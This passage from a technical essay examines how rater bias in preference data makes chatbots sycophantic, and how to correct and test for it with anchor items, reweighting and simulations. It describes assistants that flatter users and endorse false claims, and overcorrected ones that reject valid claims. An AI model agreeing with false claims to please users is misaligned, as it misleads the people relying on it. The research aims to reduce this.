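The ratings are identical, but B is now the better note. Gamba and colleagues conclude that no method can recover the order of quality from ratings alone.

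Software still has to return one answer, and that answer depends on a penalty on large parameter values, which programmers usually add to keep the estimates stable. Under the paper's assumptions, this penalty puts the neutral point somewhere between the true centre and the average reviewer, so the ranking is reliable only if the average reviewer is neutral. Left-wing and right-wing reviewers might roughly balance, but that is less likely for agreement, since many people seem to like it a little and few seem to dislike it.

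Extra checks on the labels have the same weakness. Suppose a label has an even chance of being right, and a checker approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. Two independent approvals raise the chance that the label is right to 90%. But if the checkers share the annotator's bias and approve wrong labels as often as right ones, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many approve. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method for this situation, which involves keeping both explanations open and looking for a more informative check.

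### Treating the whole shared preference as bias

Without outside information, a developer can still treat everything the raters share as bias. Ferrara and colleagues tested this correction with simulated annotators who favoured responses signed with a woman's name by about one logit on average. Ordinary direct preference optimization raised a small model's chance of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%. With the correction, it rose to 55%. On data from 227 real annotators, the correction removed about half of the length that ordinary training added to answers.

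Correcting for the preference for agreement with one number for the whole pool worked as well as using a separate number for each annotator. The assistant is trained without information about who gave which vote, so only the average preference can affect its behaviour. In the test with names, a method that reweights groups of annotators who disagree removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because disagreement reveals little about a preference that everyone has. Developers can therefore correct the shared part of the preference without annotator identifiers, provided they know its size.

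Ferrara and colleagues didn't test agreement, and their default setting would work badly for it. A name in a signature has nothing to do with quality, so any preference for it is bias, but agreeing with a false claim makes an answer worse, and raters are right to mark it down. The invented rater described earlier, who judges carefully but adds one logit for agreement, has log-odds of −0.39 of choosing the agreeing answer on false claims. The default correction would treat the −0.39 as a bias against agreement and keep the assistant close to its starting behaviour. An assistant that began by agreeing with 20% of false claims would stay near that rate, whereas ordinary training with $\beta = 2$ would have cut it to about 10%.

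The developer can instead choose a target rate. Ferrara and colleagues did this with an already biased model, reducing its use of women's names from 96% to about 50%. A low target for agreement with false claims is easy to defend. But this is another form of the agreement penalty, and the developer picks the penalty's size to get the desired behaviour, without measuring the raters' errors.

The correction also removes only the features that the developer names. When Ferrara and colleagues named one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the model. Someone correcting for sycophancy would need to name praise as well as agreement.

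### Estimate the shared part from anchor items

Anchor items supply the missing information because their correct scores come from outside the pool. Gamba and colleagues suggest using examples labelled by experts, or signs of quality such as whether a note cites sources. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from annotators the developer knows to be unbiased, but leave this to future work.

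For pointwise ratings, suppose experts score some anchor responses and the developer mixes them into the raters' ordinary work. The numbers are invented.

| Anchor response | Expert score | Pool's average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a false claim | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Agrees with the false claim | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The pool of raters scores the correction half a point too high, which is shared leniency. It scores the agreeing response 1.5 points too high, so the remaining 1 point is the shared preference for agreement. The analyst needs both kinds of anchor to separate the two errors. In the Rasch model, the analyst fixes the quality of the anchor responses at the experts' values and estimates the average severity and agreement terms from the raters' scores.

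As Gamba and colleagues point out, using expert labels makes the experts' own perspective the standard. If the experts also scored the agreeing response 0.3 points too high, the estimate would be 0.3 points too low.

For comparisons, an obvious anchor is a false claim with two answers, one that corrects it and one that agrees with it, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiment with mistaken users. But knowing which answer is right isn't enough to estimate the raters' bias. If the correction is better by a quality gap of $d$ logits and the raters share a bias toward agreement of $b$, their log-odds of choosing the correction are $d - b$. Raters who choose it 71% of the time have log-odds of 0.9, which could mean a gap of 0.9 and no bias, or a gap of 1.4 and a bias of 0.5.

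To find $d$, the developer can show raters the same two answers after a question in which the user expresses no opinion. Sharma and colleagues wrote their test prompts in both forms, a neutral question and a version that adds something like "I think the answer is India, but I'm really not sure." One answer might say that China grew the most rice in 2020, and the other that India did. After the neutral question, neither answer can agree with the user's opinion, so the raters' choices depend only on $d$.

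| Version of the question | Raters who choose the correct answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| User gives no opinion | 80% | 1.39 |
| User believes the wrong answer | 71% | 0.90 |
| Difference (shared agreement preference) | | 0.49 |

These numbers fit the three raters in the earlier example. Adding about 0.5 to their centred preferences of −0.3, 0 and +0.3 recovers the true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 from the agreeing answer's reward turns its false lead of 0.2 into the correct deficit of 0.3.

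This correction can differ from the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. For the careful rater who adds one logit for agreement, that penalty would be zero because training already reduces sycophancy. The anchors would still reveal the extra logit, and removing it would reduce sycophancy further, to the level an unbiased rater would produce.

A few practical details affect the result:

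- The two answers should be equally warm. If the correction is curt and the agreeing answer is kind, the estimate will include a liking for kindness.
- No rater should see both versions of a question, because the repetition would reveal the test.
- The developer needs many different questions and a lot of judgments. With the percentages above and independent judgments, 400 for each version give a margin of error of about 0.33 logits, and 1,000 give about 0.21.

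### Does the estimate carry over to other questions?

The correction assumes that raters reward agreement as much on ordinary questions as on the anchors, and that the user's opinion doesn't change how much better the right answer is. Both assumptions are doubtful. Raters can look up rice production but not who was at fault in a quarrel, so factual anchors may underestimate the preference on personal questions. The public datasets also showed different margins for factual and moral claims.

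Some anchors don't need a known answer. Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots for feedback on poems and arguments and varied whether the user claimed to have written them. They reasoned that the quality of a passage depends only on its content. A developer could test raters the same way, by showing them a critical review and a glowing review of the same poem and varying whether the user wrote it. If raters choose the glowing review more often when the user wrote the poem, the difference measures their preference for praise, even though nobody has judged the poem's quality. The reviews would again need a similar tone, because an author may reasonably want criticism put more gently.

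Developers can partly test whether an estimate carries over. They can estimate the preference from factual anchors, use it to predict raters' choices on the poems, and compare the prediction with what the raters choose. If the two differ, each kind of question needs its own estimate. Contested questions about politics or relationships may have no suitable anchors, and any correction there is largely a guess.

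### Individual preferences are hard to estimate

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show how difficult it is to correct each person's feedback for that person's own preference when the raters are ordinary users. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people asked their own questions and rated up to four models' responses to each. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses, with a median of six conversations per person. They measured 12 features of each response, including its length and how many phrases of praise or validation it contained.

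People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length. But when the researchers estimated each person's preferences separately from two halves of their conversations, the correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged only 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so little data. Even if the true differences between people had been twice as large, the correlation would have been at most 0.13.

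The estimates were correspondingly poor at predicting choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better model that still treated everyone alike raised it by 1.11 points.

The study provides little evidence about agreement specifically. Validation phrases weren't among the five features on which people differed most, but counting phrases is a crude measure that doesn't account for whether the user was right.

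Asking people what they value may not help either. Before starting, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. On average, those ratings had no detectable relationship with how much they rewarded the text features designed to measure the same qualities. Specific requests were more informative, because people who asked in written feedback for shorter answers did give length less weight. An annotator's general statement that honesty matters is therefore weak evidence that they will choose honest answers.

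Paid annotators are a more promising case because they make far more judgments. In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, each annotator made over 400, and the estimates of individual bias correlated with the true values at 0.95 and 0.98. Real annotators would be less predictable, since the simulated ones followed the statistical model exactly. Anchors alone would rarely be enough. If an annotator judged 20 anchors of each version in the rice example, the margin of error would be about 1.5 logits, so the anchors could reveal only extreme cases.

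A sensible compromise is to start each annotator's estimate at the pool's average and move it away only as evidence accumulates. The individual estimates can show who needs more training, but the average matters more for correcting the reward and is much easier to estimate.

### Collect feedback that rewards agreement less

A developer who is still collecting data can try to reduce the preference at its source, for example by using labellers who didn't write the prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters often favour the response that matches their own belief. Someone who writes a prompt containing a misconception usually believes it, so the effect should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts.

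Suppose 30% of people believe a certain myth. Believers choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. If the believers who wrote the prompts judge the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of the time. If randomly chosen labellers judge them, it wins 45% of the time (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30%).

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from prompt authors therefore produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than feedback from independent labellers, but they didn't test this. A developer could test it cheaply by asking independent labellers to judge pairs that prompt authors have already judged, then comparing the two groups' judgements on false claims.

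Even if the conjecture is right, independent labelling does little about myths that most people believe, or about raters who prefer flattery in disputes that aren't their own, as participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did. Strangers may also misunderstand what the author wanted, which would make their judgments less accurate on ordinary questions.

Anchors can also be used to train raters, and frame-of-reference training is well suited to this. The examples should include unwarranted praise and one-sided accounts of quarrels as well as factual errors, or raters may learn only to check facts. The developer should keep a separate set of anchors to measure the result, because raters who remember the training examples will look less biased than they are.

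Scoring accuracy and tone separately could keep raters from mistaking a pleasant style for correctness. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers modest evidence that people can make such distinctions. Three annotators judged 48 conversations on three questions: whether the user had given a cue, whether the response had shifted towards the user, and whether this had made the response worse. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the shift and 0.72 for the loss of quality. But two of the three annotators also wrote the paper, and ordinary raters may find the task harder.

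Asking raters separate questions doesn't guarantee that they judge each quality separately. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Ratings of different qualities also had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. Better models may be better at most things, but a halo effect would produce the same correlation. A stricter design would have different people rate accuracy and tone, and would hide the user's opinion from those rating accuracy. Those raters could still favour answers that match their own beliefs, but they couldn't reward an answer for agreeing with the user.

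Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting the data by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user seems to correction, and what the claim is about. They worry that a model trained mostly on valid claims will learn to associate agreement with reward, even though the agreement was rewarded for good reasons. In the earlier example, where 80% of claims were valid, counting each comparison about an invalid claim four times would give valid and invalid claims equal total weight.

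| Rater | Overall margin for agreement before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | +36 | 0 |
| Careful, but adds one logit for agreement | +63 | +32 |

Reweighting removes the whole margin for the careful rater. For the biased rater it removes about half, and the remainder comes from the bias. Reweighting is useful alongside an anchor-based correction but can't replace it. It also increases the effect of mistakes in the validity labels, since a valid claim that the grader marks as invalid would count four times.

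### A hypothesis about working conditions

A shared preference might come partly from raters' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that prolonged stress or distressing material could change what annotators reward. The paper proposes a way to test this but doesn't show that it happens. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from choosing the better response. The paper suggests that strain might carry over when the same people move between these tasks.

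If the hypothesis is right, hiring more annotators under the same conditions wouldn't help. Suppose rested annotators choose the more validating of two equally good responses 50% of the time and exhausted ones choose it 60% of the time. If half of all judgments come from exhausted people, the validating response wins 55% of comparisons, however many annotators the company employs.

The paper separates this effect from sycophancy, because strain could change what people reward even when a response doesn't endorse the user's beliefs. Strain could still contribute to sycophancy if exhausted raters found validation especially appealing or correction especially tiresome. To check, developers could record the time of each judgment, how long the annotator had been working and what they had seen just before, then place similar anchors early and late in a shift. If raters preferred agreement more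 strongly late in the shift, that would support the hypothesis, and shorter shifts or more breaks might reduce the bias. But strain that lasted all day or for months would affect both sets of anchors, so this comparison would miss it.

### Warmth that users legitimately want

People often turn to a chatbot for comfort, so a developer who corrects for their preference for supportive answers may be overriding a reasonable wish. The mathematics gives this objection some force. Ferrara and colleagues note that choices alone can't distinguish a feature that people rightly value from one that everyone is biased towards. Gamba and colleagues consider whether any neutral point deserves special status. In their analysis, treating the average reviewer as neutral gives the ranking that best satisfies the reviewers on average, and by that standard the shared preference isn't an error.

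The best reply is to correct only agreement with invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues hold that a model should affirm valid claims, respect real preferences and acknowledge people's experiences. Suppose a student says that an exam went badly and that they feel stupid. The model can respond kindly without endorsing anything false. If the student adds that staying up all night is the best way to prepare for the next exam, the model should correct this, but it can be just as kind. The correction should lower the reward for endorsing the all-nighter but not the reward for kindness.

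Limiting the correction in this way does little harm on valid claims. Nearly all good answers to a correct claim agree with it, so a bonus for agreement raises their rewards equally and doesn't affect the choice between them. It matters that the training data include answers that correct the user warmly. If every answer that corrects the user is cold, the reward model can't separate raters' dislike of disagreement from their dislike of the tone, and a penalty on agreement could make the assistant colder.

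The reply is less helpful when nobody can say whether the user is right, as in many quarrels and most questions of values. Leaving such cases uncorrected respects users' wishes but keeps whatever flattery the raters rewarded. Correcting them requires someone at the company to decide which side is mistaken. Ferrara and colleagues say that the people affected should help decide what counts as bias, and their involvement would matter most in these cases.

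## Test whether the correction reduced sycophancy

A correction can succeed statistically and still leave the chatbot as sycophantic as before. To test whether it reduced sycophancy, a developer has to train one model on the original ratings and another on the corrected ones, then compare how sycophantic they are. No published study appears to have done this for rater severity.

Several studies have done part of this test. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected ratings of summaries but trained nothing on them. Kennedy and colleagues trained a network on severity-adjusted scores, but to measure hate speech. *Beyond Reward Hacking* describes a retrained reward model, a chatbot fine-tuned against it and a test of sycophancy, but the bias in that experiment came from 1,727 partly synthetic examples, not from differences between raters.

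Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) provide the best design to follow in *From Constitutions to Control*. They built a reward by scoring behaviours separately, such as overstating certainty or giving harsh feedback, and weighting each one. They then changed selected weights while keeping the prompts, candidate responses and training procedure the same. Penalizing sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics excluded from training. But the original weights came from AI feedback, so the experiment provides little evidence about human raters.

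### Train on five versions of the same judgments

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that public datasets don't reliably include rater identifiers, so the experiment probably needs new data. Several raters should score both answers to each prompt and say which is better. The developer can then select scores from this full set to simulate different people rating different answers, which is how leniency gets into real ratings.

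Every answer also needs a label for how much it agrees with the user, which a language model can supply. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), sycophancy scores from two language models matched researchers' scores about as well as the researchers' scores matched each other.

| Version | What the reward model learns from |
|---|---|
| Raw ratings | One score per answer, usually from different raters |
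| Severity-corrected ratings | The same scores, minus each rater's estimated leniency |
| Comparisons | Which of the two answers a single rater preferred |
| Anchored correction | Severity-corrected ratings, minus the agreement preference that anchor items reveal |
| Agreement penalty | Raw ratings, with a penalty on the reward for endorsing a false claim |

Everything else should stay the same, including the starting model, the number of judgments and the amount of training. The developer should also train each version several times with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data can produce different models.

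If rater leniency causes the sycophancy, correcting for severity should reduce it, and so should switching from ratings to comparisons. If the cause is raters' shared preference for agreement, neither change should help much, but the anchored correction and the penalty should. The penalty should work in both cases because it lowers the reward for endorsing a false claim, whatever made that reward too high, so its success wouldn't identify the cause. Comparing raw with severity-corrected ratings is the most informative test.

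A third possibility is that most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began, as Yang and colleagues found in three open models. The five reward models might then differ while the five chatbots all stay close to the starting model. The developer should therefore test the starting model too.

The developer could also test whether lenient raters are the ones who reward flattery by training one version of the model without the most lenient quarter of raters and another without a random quarter. If dropping the lenient raters reduced sycophancy more, even when raters compared responses instead of scoring them, that would support the idea.

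The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another common adjustment, which gives each annotator a single "rationality" parameter to account for differences in how consistently they choose. Because the parameter has the same value in every context, it can't represent someone who judges well except when an answer agrees with the user.

### Try the analysis on simulated raters first

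A small simulation can catch mistakes before anyone pays for training, because the programmer knows every rater's true leniency and agreement preference. In this one, rater $j$ gives answer $i$ the score

$$s_{ij} = q_i + c_j + b\,a_i + e_{ij}$$

As before, $q_i$ is quality, $c_j$ is leniency and $b$ is the shared agreement preference, which counts only when the answer agrees with the user ($a_i = 1$, otherwise 0). The new term $e_{ij}$ is random error. The settings extend the earlier example of an honest answer worth 4 and a flattering one worth 3:

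- **Raters:** 20 lenient raters with $c_j = 1$ and 20 severe raters with $c_j = -1$. The error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
- **Answers:** 2,000 false claims, each with a correction of quality 4 and an agreeing answer of quality 3. Each answer gets one score.
- **Assignment:** either random, or split so that lenient raters score 90% of the agreeing answers and severe raters score 90% of the corrections.
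- **Linkage:** all 40 raters score the same 100 answers to questions where the user gives no opinion. A rater's average on these, minus the pool's average, estimates their leniency.
- **Comparisons:** for each claim, a random rater picks the agreeing answer with log-odds of $-1 + b$, which treats one point as one logit.
- **Anchors:** raters score 400 pairs of answers after a neutral question and 400 after a question in which the user states the false belief. One rater scores both answers in a pair. The change in the average gap between the two answers estimates $b$.

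The reward model here consists of two averages, one for agreeing answers and one for corrections, so simple arithmetic gives the expected results. For example, with split assignment and no agreement preference, agreeing answers average 3 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 3.8 and corrections average 4 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 3.2, so agreeing answers score 0.6 higher.

The table shows the expected lead of the agreeing answer in three cases. The percentages come from applying the earlier odds formula to a model that initially agrees with 20% of false claims and is trained with $\beta = 2$.

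| Version | Leniency only: split assignment, $b = 0$ | Shared preference only: random assignment, $b = 1.5$ | Both: split assignment, $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | +0.6 (45%) | +0.5 (40%) | +2.1 (94%) |
| Severity-corrected ratings | −1 (3%) | +0.5 (40%) | +0.5 (40%) |
| Comparisons | −1 (3%) | +0.5 (40%) | +0.5 (40%) |
| Anchored correction | −1 (3%) | −1 (3%) | −1 (3%) |
| Smallest sufficient penalty | 0 (20%) | 0 (20%) | 0 (20%) |

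Leniency alone and a shared preference alone give almost the same result with raw ratings, so you can't tell from a sycophantic reward model which one produced it. Correcting for severity separates them. A working program should usually produce results within 0.1 of these leads, or within about 0.2 for the anchored correction, which also includes the error in estimating $b$.

If the analyst estimates leniency from each rater's average on the false claims instead of the shared answers, the corrected lead in the last column is about +0.2 instead of +0.5. Those averages include part of the preference for agreement, so the analyst would attribute too much of the problem to leniency.

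Another variation gives the 20 lenient raters an agreement preference of 3 points and the severe raters none. The average preference is still 1.5 points, so with random assignment, correcting for severity leaves the lead at +0.5. Dropping the lenient raters changes the lead to −1. Even if only lenient raters rewarded flattery, then, correcting their leniency wouldn't remove that reward.

The anchors can also give a wrong estimate of raters' preference for agreement. If that preference is 1 point on the anchors but 1.5 on ordinary questions, the anchored correction leaves a lead of −0.5, and the trained model agrees with about 8% of false claims instead of 3%. It would also be worth rounding the scores to a five-point scale to see how much information is lost at the top.

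A developer can then add a known bias to real text. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding "Yes, you are right." to a chosen share of training responses, such as 40%, and testing whether the reward model then gives high scores to flattering but wrong responses. This test is useful for checking the training code, but not for detecting subtler flattery.

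### Measure the reward and the behaviour

The reward gap shows whether a correction changed what the reward model favours. The developer collects several agreeing and several correcting answers, similar in tone, to false claims that weren't in the training data, then scores them with each reward model and compares the averages. The models' scores are in different units, since some versions learn from points and others from logits. Shapira and colleagues divided scores by their spread within each prompt when they compared gaps across prompts, and doing so would help here too. Reporting the share of prompts on which agreement scores higher is simpler still.

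The units affect training too, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A correction that only shrank the rewards would weaken training and could therefore appear to fix sycophancy. To avoid this, the developer should compare chatbots that have moved equally far from the starting model. Best-of-N selection also avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking of the responses.

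It is best to use both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, since they can give different results. Sharma and colleagues tested how often a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The model repeated the mistake less often under best-of-N selection with the reward model used to train Claude 2, but more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two tests started from different models, which may explain part of the difference.

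The same researchers also compared Claude 2's reward model with an oracle, a hypothetical reward model that always prefers the truth. They told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used each reward model to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model and about 25% with the oracle. An oracle shows the most that any correction could achieve with the available responses, so it is a good benchmark for the five versions.

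Training runs need to be long enough for differences to appear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed values that seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by only 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, but by 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

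Detecting effects that small also requires a large test set. With about 3,300 test messages and a sycophancy rate near 38%, as in that experiment, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 2.3 points if the samples are independent. Giving every model the same messages should reduce that margin, but it can't account for variation between training runs.

The chatbot should also keep affirming valid claims. Fein and colleagues tested this in reward models by measuring how often a user's wrong suggestion switched the model away from a right answer, and how often a right suggestion switched it from a wrong answer to the right one. A good correction lowers the first rate without lowering the second. One set of questions is not enough to test a correction, because their own had inconsistent effects. In one reward model, it cut the first rate from 50% to 36% on general-knowledge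 questions but raised it from 76% to 89% on mathematics problems.

Feedback on people's work also needs to be checked for being too harsh as well as too soft. Gaebler and colleagues score the two separately. On a single scale, a chatbot that was too harsh half the time and too soft the other half could look balanced.

### Choose tests of sycophancy

Three public tests cover different kinds of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues created SycophancyEval, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues created SycoDrift. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces the third test, which has the same name as the paper.

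| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Evidence that it works | Can it show overcorrection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycophancyEval | Changing an answer or an assessment to suit the user | Most parts have known answers; GPT-4 judges how positive feedback is | Partly, because some users suggest the right answer |
| SycoDrift | Failing to challenge a claim that calls for it | Its grader matched people's labels on over 90% of responses in two checks | No, because it contains no valid claims |
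| Social Sycophancy Scale | Uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, as a reader perceives them | In two studies, people gave flattering chatbots much higher scores than challenging ones | No, because more disagreement always lowers the score |

SycophancyEval is best for factual questions. It tests whether a model changes a right answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", adopts an answer the user suggests, or repeats the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. It also compares the model's feedback on the same text when the user claims to like or dislike it. Papadatos and Freedman explain that a model with no sycophancy would be equally likely to give more positive feedback in both cases, while a completely sycophantic model would always do so when the user likes the text and never when the user dislikes it.

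SycoDrift covers a wider range, including moral claims and users' beliefs about themselves. Its 3,298 messages come from 953 synthetic users, who apply pressure through tactics such as flattery or hostility. Two AI judges both found the intended tactic clear in only 52% of a sample of messages, so the overall sycophancy rate is more trustworthy than a breakdown by tactic. The starting model also matters, because sycophancy rates ranged from 0.2% to 48% across 14 models, and a model near zero has little room to improve. A developer could detect overcorrection by adding valid claims and using the same grader, which has a separate label for unwarranted criticism.

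The Social Sycophancy Scale suits conversations with no right answer, such as those about relationships. Readers rate eight statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5, for example that it "showed excessive flattery". In two studies, chatbots told to flatter averaged 4.1 and 3.9, while those told to challenge the user averaged 2.7 and 2.9. These results don't show that the scale can detect the smaller change a correction might produce.

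A drop on this scale could also mean that the chatbot has become colder. Scores rose with perceived empathy (r = 0.32 and 0.24), and people trusted excited chatbots more but obsequious ones less. Developers should therefore report the scale's three parts separately. The readers will also differ in severity, so each should rate conversations from all five versions without knowing which version produced them.

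In any test, the grader should be different from the detector used for the agreement penalty. Otherwise, a better score may only mean that the chatbot learned to avoid what that detector recognizes.

### Recognize false signs of success

Raters can agree more often even as their judgments get worse, so higher agreement doesn't show that the correction worked. If two raters each choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on about 53% of pairs. If training leads both to choose it 95% of the time, they agree on about 90%.

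A lower average score is no better as evidence, because flattering answers can still be just as far ahead.

User ratings are also unreliable, since people in Naveed and Fain's study were less satisfied with the chatbot that put accuracy first. A model that has become less sycophantic could therefore score worse in an ordinary A/B test.

The most serious false sign of success is a chatbot that endorses fewer false claims because it disagrees with everyone. Testing it on valid claims reveals the problem, because it rejects those too. The average of its log-odds of agreeing with valid claims and with false claims measures its overall lean toward agreeing or disagreeing, as in the earlier estimate of a rater's agreement bonus. The difference between the two log-odds measures how well it tells valid claims from false ones. The percentages below are invented.

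| Chatbot | Agrees with valid claims | Agrees with false claims | Lean towards agreement, in logits | Separation of valid from false, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 90% | 40% | +0.9 | 2.6 |
| Overcorrected | 60% | 10% | −0.9 | 2.6 |
| Balanced | 79% | 21% | 0 | 2.6 |
| Balanced, with better judgment | 90% | 10% | 0 | 4.4 |

A test with only false claims would give the overcorrected chatbot the same score as the one with better judgment. But the overcorrected chatbot is no better than the original at telling valid claims from false ones, and it is as biased against users as the original was in their favor. The balanced chatbot no longer has that bias, but it rejects more valid claims than the original did. To remove the bias without rejecting more valid claims, the chatbot has to get better at recognizing when the user is right, and correcting the ratings for bias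 may not teach it to do that.
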